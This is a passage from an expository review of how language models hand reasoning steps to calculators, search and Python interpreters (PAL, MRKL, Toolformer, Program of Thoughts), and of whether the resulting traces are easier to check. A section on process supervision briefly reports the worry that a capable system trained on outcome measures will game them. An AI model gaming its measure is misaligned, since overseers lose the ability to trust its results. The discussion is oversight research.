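# Delegating steps of language-model reasoning to code and external tools, and whether this made the reasoning easier to verify

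## Why decomposed reasoning needs checking, and what there is to check

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time, adding each to the text before it produces the next. Such models do better on problems with several steps if they write the steps out before they answer. In 2022 several research groups moved some of those steps out of the model. The model writes a request, a calculator does the sum, a Python interpreter runs the program or a search engine looks up the fact, and the model uses the result. The groups mostly wanted more correct answers, but some also claimed that reasoning of this kind is easier to follow and verify.

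That second claim compares two kinds of record. A free-text trace is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes in ordinary language and carries out itself. An executed step is one that a program outside the model carries out, leaving a record of its input and output. The checker is the person or system that tries to determine whether the trace and its answer are correct.

### Writing the steps out

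Few-shot prompting means placing a few solved examples before the question so that the model continues the pattern. Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* that this does not change the model's parameters. The examples have an effect only while they are in the prompt.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added worked reasoning to the examples in a few-shot prompt. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans with 3 balls in each. An ordinary few-shot example would follow the question with just the answer, 11, but the chain-of-thought version first explains that Roger started with 5, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Given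 the ordinary example, it answers 27. Given the worked one, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 56.9% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, up from 17.9%. Smaller models gained nothing, and their chains were fluent but illogical.

After writing "5 + 6 =", the model produces the 11 by the same word-by-word prediction that produced "tennis balls" earlier, with no separate step to do the addition. So a trace can set up a problem correctly and still contain a wrong sum.

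Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers that LaMDA, an older Google model, gave to GSM8K problems. In 46% the chain of reasoning was nearly right, apart from a calculator error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% badly misunderstood the question or were incoherent. The team also used Python to recompute the equations in the finished chains, carrying corrected results into later equations. This raised LaMDA's accuracy from 14.3% to 17.8% and PaLM's from 56.9% to 58.6%. In both cases that is a net recovery of about one wrong answer in twenty-five, which suggests that pure arithmetic explains only a small part even of the near misses. However, the arithmetic in GSM8K is easy. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work finding that about half the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8. A calculator would have more errors to correct in problems with longer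 numbers.

### From WebGPT to Toolformer

Wei and colleagues added their calculator afterwards, but other groups designed whole systems around dividing the work between a model and external tools. OpenAI's WebGPT, which searches the web and quotes what it finds, appeared in December 2021, a month before the chain-of-thought paper. AI21 Labs followed in May 2022 with MRKL, in which a component called a router decides which module or tool handles an input. ReAct, from Princeton and Google, came out in October 2022 and alternates written thoughts with actions such as searches. PAL and Program of Thoughts, released within a week of each other that November, both have the model write a program for an interpreter to run. By December, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had grouped them as work that treats reasoning as code generation. In February 2023, Meta's Toolformer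 trained a model to insert its own tool calls, which are pieces of text that name an external tool and give it arguments.

The papers on these systems claimed different benefits. Gao and colleagues designed PAL to improve accuracy. They complain that a chain of thought can be correct and still end in a wrong answer, and they use a code interpreter to prevent this. The MRKL and ReAct papers claimed that their systems were both more accurate and easier for a person to interpret. Wei and colleagues had described interpretability as "just a side effect".

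### Why oversight researchers wanted steps

One group of researchers mainly wanted steps that a person could inspect. They worried about tasks where nobody can judge the answer directly, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for such tasks called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into a series of subquestions, which the current model answers one at a time, and then combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. The model then trains to produce that final answer directly, and the slightly better model serves as the assistant next time. The person never has to solve the whole problem.

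The experiments in this work used a hard-coded algorithm in place of a person, on five toy tasks such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, so they didn't test whether people can split up real questions. Training also discards the decomposition, so the finished model has no parts for anyone to inspect and may reach its answers by a quite different route.

The term "factored cognition" comes from Ought, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes it as using programs called recipes to break a sophisticated task into many small, mostly independent ones. This is meant to make a language model's reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise it more easily.

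Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, gives a fuller argument for checking the steps. One can improve a system by rewarding final results that look good, or by judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun want supervision of process to replace supervision of outcomes, not just supplement it. They argue that outcome data for long-range forecasts and policy decisions are expensive or impossible to get, and that a sufficiently capable system trained on a measure of outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game the measure.

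They expect most real systems to fall somewhere in between, and they put WebGPT there because its stages have roles a person can understand, but it learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answer. They worry about such mixtures because, if designers tune all the parts together for one final score, the parts gradually lose their separate meanings, and a checker can no longer learn much by looking at one of them.

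The argument holds only if long tasks can be broken into short steps that make sense by themselves, and if systems built that way can perform as well as others. The post acknowledges that the record on the second point was poor, since systems trained end to end had beaten structured ones in vision and language processing. Later work in mathematics gave the step-by-step approach some support. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model (a model that scores solutions) was much more reliable when it had learned from feedback on steps, though OpenAI did not know whether the result would hold outside maths.

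### Tools in Ought's recipes

Ought did combine the two lines of work. Its *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) teaches readers to write recipes in Python, using software that logs the model calls and lets the user click through their inputs and outputs. One chapter, *Tool Use*, adds Google searches and a Python interpreter.

The search recipe has the model write a query, sends it to Google, and pastes the titles, links and snippets into the next prompt. The interpreter recipe's example is the distance covered in 578,921 days at 12,312 miles a day. Without help, the model answers 7,223,849,252 miles. This is a little over 1% off, but the first digit and the number of digits are right, so a reader would hardly notice the error. With the recipe, the model reads that it has a Python interpreter and is prompted for a useful expression. It writes 578921 * 12312,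 and Python returns 7127675352. This result is the observation, the text that a tool returns for the model to read next. The recipe inserts it into a fresh prompt as a recording of an interpreter session, and the model then answers the question correctly.

Another recipe describes web search, computation and written reasoning to the model, then runs whichever option the model gives the highest probability. For a question about the population of Germany, search gets 99%. Using the tools inside a recursive tree of subquestions, which would fully combine them with amplification, is left as an exercise for the reader. All of these are single worked examples that show how the parts fit together but give no success rates.

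### Translation, execution, reliance

A checker can use a trace to examine translation (whether each step matches what the question asks), execution (whether the step was carried out correctly), and reliance (whether the answer came from the steps at all). A good result on one of these checks implies nothing about the others.

The primer contains a clear example of a translation error. Beth bakes "4x 2 dozen batches" of cookies and 16 people share them equally, which according to the answer key makes 6 each. The model reasons that 4 × 2 = 8 batches of 24 cookies make 192, and 192 / 16 = 12. The arithmetic is correct, but the model counts the 2 twice, once in the number of batches and once in their size. The wording is unclear enough that a person might misread it too. An interpreter given the same calculations would also have returned 12. Plaat and colleagues list interpreters among the means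 of checking the validity and outcome of steps written as code, which is fair so long as validity means that the code runs. An interpreter cannot show whether the code represents the problem correctly.

A program has a clear advantage in checking execution. The primer also has a language model grade a correct solution to the cookie problem, step by step. The model gives a probability of 0.57 to the step containing 12 × 8 = 96 and 0.51 to the one containing 96 / 16 = 6, although a calculator can check the arithmetic in both. The product of the probabilities for all four steps is 0.18, even though the solution is correct.

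Correct execution can also hide an error of translation. Wei and colleagues print a problem in which Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scores 4 points in the first 20 and 25% more in the second 20. Asked for a bare equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave the result as 6. The equation is nonsense, because it adds a quarter of the minutes to the points, but it evaluates to 9, which is the right answer (4 points, then 5). Had a calculator evaluated it, a checker who looked only at answers would have passed it. A program that returns the right answer for the wrong reason is called a spurious program. Free-text reasoning can also be right by coincidence, as Wei and colleagues found in two of 50 correct answers from LaMDA.

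It is harder to tell from the text whether the model's answer relied on the written steps. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) defines a valid reasoning trace by two conditions. The trace must be connected, meaning that each step uses only statements from the given context or conclusions from earlier steps, and each conclusion must follow logically from the statements its step uses. A trace can meet both conditions and still have played no part in the answer, if the model answered from what it had learned in training.

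There is some evidence that the steps matter on average. When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write its chain before the answer, it scored 14.3% on GSM8K. With the chain after the answer, it scored 6.1%, about the same as the 6.5% it scored with no chain. But a checker cannot tell from a benchmark average whether a particular answer depended on its trace.

Creswell and Shanahan try to design their method so that the answer depends on the reasoning. In their multiple-choice setting, the prompt for choosing the final answer contains the last conclusion and the options but not the question, so the model has little except the reasoning to base its answer on. The primer's interpreter recipe is much less strict. Its last prompt repeats the question and tells the model to use the Python session "if helpful", so the model can ignore a correct result. PAL prevents this by using the program's output as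 the answer.

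## Choosing a tool and passing it the right arguments

Before a program can carry out a step, the system has to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call and what arguments to send it. The earliest systems simplified this by having only one tool or by trying every tool they had.

### Early calculators

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K and trained GPT-3 models on it to use a calculator. The worked solutions in the training data repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, as in `<<4*2=8>>8 dozen cookies`, and the models learn to write these brackets too. When a model has written an expression and an equals sign inside the brackets, the software evaluates the expression in Python and fills in the result. If Python returns an error or takes too long, the model writes the result itself.

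Hard-coded rules and a fine-tuned model added the brackets to the training solutions. This process rarely produced a wrong annotation, but it often skipped lines that could have had one, so the models were also trained on examples of arithmetic done without the calculator. In one printed solution, the 175-billion-parameter model passes the calculator a wrong number. Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The model correctly writes that 5x = 100, but then enters only the number 25 into the calculator, which returns 25. It then uses the calculator to multiply 25 by 4, which gives Jeff the whole $100. Both calculator results are correct, but the model had already divided 100 by 5 without the calculator and got 25 instead of 20.

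These calculators helped only a little. Wei and colleagues reported that a calculator raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 1.7 percentage points. Gao and colleagues reported that a calculator added 2.3 points for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, while PAL added 6.4.

Google's dialogue model LaMDA has three tools but does not have to choose between them. The first word of each output directs the rest either to the user or to the toolset (*LaMDA*, 2022). Text for the toolset goes to all three tools, which are a calculator, a translator and a search system, and a tool that cannot parse the text returns nothing. The calculator turns "135+7721" into 7856 but returns nothing for "How old is Rafael Nadal?", which the search system can handle. The software then joins the results into one list.

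LaMDA learned when to consult the toolset by imitating people. Crowdworkers picked out claims that went beyond common sense, researched them with the same tools and rewrote the model's replies. Google collected 40,000 annotated dialogue turns this way, plus 9,000 turns labelled for whether the model's own attempts were correct. Trying every tool works well enough with three harmless tools that mostly reject inputs meant for the others, but it would be a bad idea if one of them had side effects, such as sending emails.

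### MRKL

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described an architecture in which a router, itself a specialised neural network, chooses a module to handle each input. MRKL is short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. The modules can be neural networks, such as a large language model or a smaller specialised one, or conventional software, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a link to a database. The chosen module's output can be the final answer or can go on to another module. If no module fits, the input goes to the general language model, which answers as it would without tools.

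A company can add a module to such a system by retraining only the router. Modules also give the system information the language model could not have learned in training, such as today's exchange rate or a firm's list of clients.

A language model can take the user's sentence unchanged, but a calculator needs numbers and an operation, which the router has to extract from the sentence. This can require some knowledge of the world. "I lost one ball", "I dropped one ball" and "One ball was taken from me" all describe the same subtraction without using the word "minus".

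Karpas and colleagues argue that the router's choice makes the system interpretable, because a call to a particular module often supplies a rationale for the answer, as in "1+1=2 because the calculator said so". That rationale covers the module's calculation but not the translation of the question into the module's input, which is the harder part when the question is in ordinary language. The claim is weaker still when the router fails to detect that a question needs arithmetic, because the language model then answers it without calling the calculator.

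### The Jurassic-X experiments

AI21 Labs built a MRKL system called Jurassic-X and tested how reliably it could extract arguments for a calculator. The team adapted a language model with 7 billion parameters using prompt tuning, which leaves those parameters unchanged. Prompt tuning instead learns a sequence of numerical inputs to place before every question, here equivalent to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The questions came from templates such as "How much is x plus y?". The calculator did the arithmetic, so every wrong answer came from sending it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

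Accuracy varied enormously with the difference between the training questions and the test questions:

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit additions | Nine-digit additions | 1.0 |
| Numbers in words | Numbers in digits | 0.987 |
| Numbers in digits | Numbers in words | 0.156 |
| "How much is x over y?" | "The ratio of x and y is" | 0.727 |
| Additions | Divisions | 0.477 |
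| Single operations | Multiplication, then addition | 0.996 |
| Single operations | Addition, then multiplication | 0.01 |

After tuning on only 40 pairs of one-digit numbers, Jurassic-X could handle additions of up to nine digits. GPT-3 without a calculator got 25.5% of four-digit additions right and 9.3% of five-digit ones. But GPT-3 had to add the numbers itself, whereas Jurassic-X only had to copy them into a calculator, which turned out to be easy. With ten examples in its prompt instead of tuning, the same 7-billion-parameter model also got every nine-digit addition right.

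A model has to convert numbers written in words to digits before passing them to a tool, and a model trained only on digits mostly failed to do this. With examples in the prompt instead of training, accuracy on additions written in words was 100% for two-digit numbers, 38% for six-digit numbers and 0% for nine-digit numbers. With prompt tuning, accuracy on nine-digit numbers was 98%.

The failure in the last row of the table involved questions such as "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?", where one operation sits inside another. The right expression is 2 + 4 × 8, which equals 34. If the router had sent (2 + 4) × 8 instead, the calculator would have correctly computed 48, but that would have been the wrong answer to the question. Training on about half of the 29 possible two-operation forms helped, and the model exceeded 90% on 22 of the 29 when those forms were absent from its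 training. It still averaged only 29% on "Sum A and B and multiply by C".

Training was also sometimes unstable. The 0.727 for division questions with unfamiliar phrasing is an average with a standard deviation of 0.465, so some runs must have scored almost perfectly and others close to zero.

The best of these figures show that a small amount of targeted training can make argument extraction very reliable for simple, predictable questions. But every test started with the calculator already selected. Karpas and colleagues left the choice among modules "for a separate discussion" and gave no figures for it.

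### Decomposed Prompting

In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had a language model, the decomposer, both split the problem and choose the tools. It writes one sub-question at a time and names the handler that should answer it. Ordinary software sends the sub-question to that handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt, so the next sub-question can use it. To give the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the decomposer uses one handler to list the words, another to find the first letter of each word, and a third to join J and R with a space.

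A handler can be a language model with its own prompt, another trained model or a conventional program such as a search index. Developers can test each handler separately and replace it without changing the rest. Khot and colleagues found, for instance, that a GPT-3 model was bad at picking out the letter at a given position in a word, so they split the task between two handlers. One listed the letters with their positions, and the other looked up the letter at the given position. The system then joined letters from four or five words with close to 100% accuracy. A single chain of thought that spelled out the same procedure did worse, and its accuracy fell as the inputs got longer.

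The method also allows a search to depend on an earlier result. To find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured, the decomposer first searches for the manufacturer, gets Mack Rides, and then searches for that company's country. On three sets of such questions, with two models, searching in steps beat a single search using the whole question in every comparison except one, where the results were about equal.

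For arithmetic problems, Khot and colleagues added a handler that only used GPT-3 to extract the final answer from a chain of thought. The usual method is to look for the number after the words "answer is", which fails if the model ends with a sentence such as "So he will need 4 * 30 / 15 = 8 packs of gum". The handler raised accuracy from 78% to 95% on MultiArith, another set of word problems, and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is several times what a calculator added for Codex or PaLM, although the models differ, and it came entirely from answers that the model had already worked out. Evidently, a system can lose many correct answers when it passes results from one component to the next.

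The decomposer makes fewer decisions than a general router would, because a person writes its prompt for one kind of task and includes examples of the handlers that task needs. Even so, Khot and colleagues used only models the size of GPT-3 for this role, because only these could reliably produce the required format.

### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) used no such task-specific examples. They wanted a model to learn from its own predictions when a tool call was worth making. They used GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, with a large collection of web text and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. Given a few examples of each tool in its prompt, the model proposed calls at various places in the text. Software ran all the calls and kept those whose results helped the model predict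 the next few words. They then trained the model on the same text with those calls inserted.

The rule for keeping a call uses the model's loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A better prediction has a lower loss. Let L⁺ be the loss on the text after the call when the model has seen the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss with no call at all or the loss with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The system keeps the call if

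L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where the threshold τ is 1.0 for most tools. For the calculator and the translator, which yielded few examples, it is 0.5. Including the call without its result in L⁻ makes sure that the tool's answer helps, and not just the wording of the question. The loss is a weighted average over the next five tokens, with more weight on the nearer ones, so the result has to be useful almost immediately.

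Suppose, for simplicity, that only the next token counts. The model gives it a probability of 0.10 with no call, 0.12 with the call alone and 0.60 with the call and its result. The losses are 2.30, 2.12 and 0.51. L⁻ is therefore 2.12, which is 1.61 more than the loss with the result, so the call stays. If the result had raised the probability only to 0.25, the difference would have been 0.73, which is enough for a calculator call but too little for a search. With only one token, a threshold of 1.0 means that the result must make it at least 2.7 times as probable.

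Schick and colleagues print some real calls with their scores. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before that length appears in the text, scores 2.08. In a medical text where 85 patients (23%) reached a hospital ward alive, the model used a calculator to divide 85 by 23, a number of people by a percentage. The result, 3.70, did not help predict the next figure, 65%, and the call scores −0.02. The filter would discard this call, although the arithmetic is correct. It would also discard some good calls, such as a calendar lookup that Schick and colleagues considered useful but that scored only 0.33.

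The filter works because the rest of the text already exists. When the finished model answers a new question, it has no known continuation to compare with, so a call like 85 / 23 would not be filtered out.

On ASDiv, a set of simple maths word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4% with tool calls and 14.8% with them disabled. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0% without tools. Toolformer's gain from tools was much bigger than PaLM's from a calculator, presumably because GPT-J was far worse at arithmetic and gave its answers without writing out any steps.

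But Schick and colleagues had to loosen the decoding rule to make the model use its tools more often. Under ordinary decoding, a model starts a call only if the marker that opens one is the most likely next token. Toolformer starts one whenever that marker is among the ten most likely. On the factual questions of the WebQuestions dataset, the model made calls on 8.5% of questions under ordinary decoding and scored 19.3%. With the looser rule, it made a call every time and scored 26.3%. Even under ordinary decoding, the model sometimes chose sensibly when to make a call. On T-REx, which tests facts from Wikipedia, it made calls on 40.3% of the items and scored 44.3% on those it answered without one, compared with 34.9% over the whole set when it had no tools.

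Even with the looser rule, the model called the translator for only 7.3% of questions in Hindi, compared with 63.8% to 94.9% in five other languages. Whether it called a tool often depended on the exact wording of the input. It also could not use one tool's output as another's input, because its training data contained no examples of this.

### Tool choice in 2025 and 2026

LaMDA, Jurassic-X and Toolformer were trained on human corrections, templates or filtered calls to use a fixed set of tools. Current models usually learn about their tools from descriptions in the prompt, so they can use tools that weren't in their training. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of parameters (the inputs it accepts). The model writes a structured call with the tool's name and a value for each required parameter,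 then receives the result as an observation.

The choice therefore depends heavily on the descriptions. Hallinan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, both released in 2025, on tasks such as fetching the current weather, with two to four tools to choose from. With full documentation, accuracy reached 95%. The team then disguised the tools' names and removed the information about parameters, but kept the descriptions of what each tool did. Accuracy fell to zero because the models kept calling the tools with no arguments.

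Even with good documentation, a model can struggle to choose a tool when the best one depends on the situation. In another test, the model plays chess by selecting a chess program to make each move. When the programs specialised in four different phases of the game, GPT-5 picked the best one 64.4% of the time with full descriptions and 23.5% without them, which is about the same as choosing at random. When the programs differed only in overall strength and the descriptions made this clear, it picked the strongest every time.

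One remedy is to improve the tool descriptions without changing the model. In Hallinan and colleagues' method, ToolObserver, a language model reads records of earlier attempts and uses them to rewrite the descriptions. This raised accuracy from zero to 86% on the tasks with missing parameters. In the chess test with specialised programs, GPT-5 made the best choice 40.1% of the time, up from 23.5% but still well below its rate with full documentation. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may choose better, but they also have to rely on what they can find out about a tool.

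### Missing calls and unused tools

With a record of tool calls, a checker can rerun a calculation or compare the arguments with the question. Anyone who sees "85 / 23" next to the sentence about hospital patients can tell that something went wrong before the calculator ran.

A call that the model should have made but didn't is harder to notice. In a maths solution, a checker can look for numbers that no calculation produced, such as the 25 in the problem about Jeff and Brad. A missing search leaves fewer signs, because a fact recalled from training reads like one the model looked up. Under ordinary decoding, Toolformer answered more than nine in ten WebQuestions items without any call. For a single item, a checker can't tell from the missing call whether the model knew the answer or guessed. Schick and colleagues could show that too few calls lowered accuracy because they reran the same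 questions with more calls and had an answer key.

To judge the choice of tool, a checker needs the list of calls and also needs to know which other tools were available and how the prompt described them. Hallinan and colleagues could score GPT-5's choices in the chess test because they had set up the programs themselves and knew which one suited each position. Such knowledge may not exist for a commercial search engine, because even the people who built it cannot fully predict which queries it will handle well.

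## Writing the steps as a program and running it

In PAL, the model writes a Python program for every question instead of choosing a tool, and an interpreter runs the program. Unlike a calculator call, which covers a single expression, a program can hold a whole solution, with later steps using earlier results.

### How PAL answers a question

One worked example in PAL's prompt for maths problems is about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The question is how much money she has left. The solution is a short program. Its first three lines store 23, 5 and 3 under the names `money_initial`, `bagels` and `bagel_cost`, and the other three calculate the answer:

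```
money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost
money_left = money_initial - money_spent
answer = money_left
```

Running the program gives 8, but the example doesn't include that number. Gao and colleagues left the answers out of all their examples because the model only has to learn to write the program. The software places a new question after the examples, and the model writes a program in the same style. The interpreter runs the whole program once, and PAL gives the output as its answer without showing it to the model first. A system could instead run the program in pieces and let the model read each result before writing more, but Gao and colleagues used a single run for simplicity.

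They describe the difference from chain-of-thought prompting in a compact notation. A chain-of-thought example has three parts, ⟨x, t, y⟩, where x is the question, t the reasoning and y the answer. A PAL example has only two, ⟨x, t⟩, and its trace t is a sequence of steps

t = [s₁, s₂, …, s_N], with each sᵢ ∈ NL ∪ PL

Each reasoning step is written in either natural language or a programming language. In the tennis-ball problem, for example, a sentence about the 5 balls Roger started with comes just before the line `tennis_balls = 5`. The model writes such sentences as comments, which begin with # and are ignored by the interpreter, so a comment could contradict the code below it without changing the answer. For maths problems, Gao and colleagues found that comments brought no further benefit, so they dropped them and relied on descriptive variable names.

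### PAL's scores

Gao and colleagues ran PAL on Codex and compared it with chain-of-thought prompting of the same model and with direct prompting, whose examples contain no reasoning. The figures are percentages of questions solved.

| Task | Direct | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| MultiArith (word problems) | 44.0 | 95.9 | 99.2 |
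| Coloured objects in a row | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Penguins in a table | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Dates | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Counting objects | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |
| Repeating words to order | 81.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 |

PAL's biggest gains over chain of thought came on tasks that are not conventional maths problems. One of these tasks has only 32 questions, so its gain of 21.8 points amounts to seven questions. In the coloured-objects task, the model has to say, for instance, what colour the thing directly to the right of a stress ball is in a row of objects. PAL's program puts the objects in a list, finds the position of the stress ball and adds one. Chain of thought became less accurate as the row got longer, but PAL stayed close to 100%.

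In the counting task, the interpreter does very little. One question lists potatoes, onions, tables, fridges and other things and asks for the number of vegetables. The model classifies the items as it writes the program, which then stores the quantity of each vegetable and adds them up.

Part of the benefit may come from the model expressing its steps more consistently in code. Gao and colleagues compared the probabilities that Codex gave to its own words in 20 coloured-object questions. In free text, it often gave low probabilities to numbers and positions, and it worded the same idea in different ways. It might call the rightmost object "the fifth item" in one solution and the "last item" in another. In code, it consistently wrote `objects[-1]`, with high probability.

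The example that opens the PAL paper also involves more than calculation. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 back from a shop. In its chain of thought, the model adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then writes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the model subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them, which would give 74. PAL can correct a translation error like this only if writing a program makes the model more likely to choose the right operation.

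### What the interpreter contributes

To find out which parts of PAL mattered, Gao and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time. In one test they took away the interpreter, so the model wrote the same kind of program but had to predict the output itself. Its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above direct prompting.

This shows that Codex could not carry out its own programs, but it overstates the interpreter's value. The line `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` does not contain the number 15. A model predicting the final output from such lines must do the whole calculation at once, whereas with chain of thought it can write down 15 and then subtract it from 23. This is probably why the version without an interpreter did so much worse than chain of thought, which scored 65.6%. PAL's gain over chain of thought, Codex's best result in ordinary language, was 6.4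 points.

The interpreter is also not enough by itself. In another version, the examples put each solution into one expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`. Python could evaluate these just as reliably, but the score was 47.8%, because the model chose the right calculation much less often than when it wrote one step at a time. The paper's text describes this score as the level of direct prompting, although its table puts direct prompting at 19.7%.

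Accuracy also depended on variable names. When Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive names in the examples with single letters, so that the bagel program contained lines such as `d = b * c`, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% they report for chain of thought in that comparison. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0%. Python runs all three versions identically, so the loss must have come from the model writing worse programs. Descriptive names also help a human checker, who cannot tell from `d = b * c` alone whether b and c are the right things to multiply.

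Writing the steps as a program helps only if the model is fairly good at writing code. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model trained mainly on ordinary text, PAL solved 8.6% of GSM8K and chain of thought solved 26.5%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, PAL solved 65.8% and chain of thought solved 46.9%. Both scores were higher with text-davinci-003, but PAL's lead shrank to 4.5 points.

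### Program of Thoughts

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly the same method and gives three reasons for using it: language models make arithmetic mistakes, cannot solve complicated equations, and are very inefficient at repeating an operation many times. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, about half of one per cent. A program can repeat an addition 50 times with only a few lines of code.

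The model can use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to solve equations. In one example, finding an interest rate requires solving a cubic equation. The program names the unknown, builds the equation from named quantities and passes it to SymPy. The model has to set up the equation correctly but does not have to solve it.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method with no worked examples, just an instruction to write a program. The model sometimes did its reasoning in comments and left little for the interpreter to run. They fixed this by slightly lowering the probability of the # sign, which starts a comment. Without examples, Program of Thoughts averaged 66.1% on five sets of word problems, compared with 53.7% for chain of thought. But Codex wrote the programs and GPT-3 wrote the chains of thought, so part of the gap may come from the difference in models.

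Codex was given examples in the prompt and tested on four sets of word problems and three sets of questions about financial tables and text. The last two columns of the table show results from a vote among 40 attempts.

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Program of Thoughts | Chain of thought, voting | Program of Thoughts, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 54.1 | 52.0 | 58.6 |
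| SVAMP | 76.4 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| TabMWP | 65.2 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| FinQA (finance) | 40.4 | 64.5 | 44.4 | 68.1 |
| ConvFinQA (finance) | 45.6 | 64.6 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 70.2 |
| Average | 56.7 | 68.9 | 63.9 | 73.6 |

The average gain from a single program was about 12 points, and the largest gains were on FinQA and ConvFinQA. Chen and colleagues attribute these two gains to chain-of-thought miscalculations with large numbers, often in the millions. On FinQA they accepted chain-of-thought answers within 0.1% of the correct one, so rounding cannot explain the 24-point difference.

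Correcting the arithmetic in a finished chain of thought helped less than writing the steps as a program. On GSM8K, the calculator raised Codex's chain-of-thought score by 2.3 points but left it 6.2 points below Program of Thoughts. Chen and colleagues blame the software that applied the calculator, which was too rigid to find many of the calculations it should have corrected. Program of Thoughts avoids this problem because the interpreter runs the whole program.

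The ablations for Program of Thoughts agree closely with those for PAL. Replacing the variable names with a, b and c lowered the GSM8K score from 71.6% to 60.2%, and asking for one final equation lowered it to 45.8%. On SVAMP, where the problems are simpler, the same changes lowered the score by only 1.4 and 3.3 points. The two methods scored about the same on GSM8K, but Program of Thoughts scored about six points higher on SVAMP. Part of that difference may come from the examples in the prompt, since Chen and colleagues selected theirs for each dataset using a small validation set, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly reused examples from earlier work.

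Sometimes the program's output is only an intermediate result. One multiple-choice question in AQuA asks when two trains will meet, and the program returns 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m. The model then works out in ordinary language which of the listed times this matches (2.05 hours is 2 hours and 3 minutes, which gives 1:03 p.m.). This last step is free text again, and the model can get it wrong even when the program has run correctly.

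Most of the remaining failures were errors in translating the question into a program. Of 198 wrong answers on TAT-QA, Chen and colleagues found that 47% used the wrong values from the table or text, 33% used the wrong logic and 15% did both. They judged the other 5% to be correct after all.

Running code that a model has written also carries a risk that a written solution does not, because the code might do something harmful, such as deleting files. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by letting programs use only a fixed set of modules. They say this works for maths but might be too restrictive for other tasks.

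### Voting over program outputs

A model can write different solutions to the same problem if the software samples its words at random instead of always taking the most likely one. For majority voting, Gao and colleagues had Codex write 40 programs for each question, ran them all and took the most common output as the answer. Programs with different variable names or step order count as agreeing if they return the same number.

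Voting raised PAL's score on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.4% and chain of thought's from 65.6% to 78.0%, so PAL's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. Chen and colleagues also found that voting narrowed the lead of programs over chain of thought on GSM8K, but on FinQA the lead fell only from 24.1 points to 23.7.

The likely reason is that voting removes only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. On GSM8K, a model that occasionally gets a simple sum wrong will usually get it right in most of its 40 attempts, and its wrong answers will be scattered. With seven-digit numbers, the model may rarely get every digit right, so the correct answer doesn't win the vote, whereas an interpreter does the arithmetic correctly on the first attempt.

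A majority vote among programs does not correct a misreading that most of them share. If 30 of 40 programs subtract the 6 returned loaves, the majority answer is the wrong one, 62. Agreement between programs gives a checker some evidence that a translation is right, but less than it seems to, because the same model wrote them all from the same prompt.

### GSM-Hard

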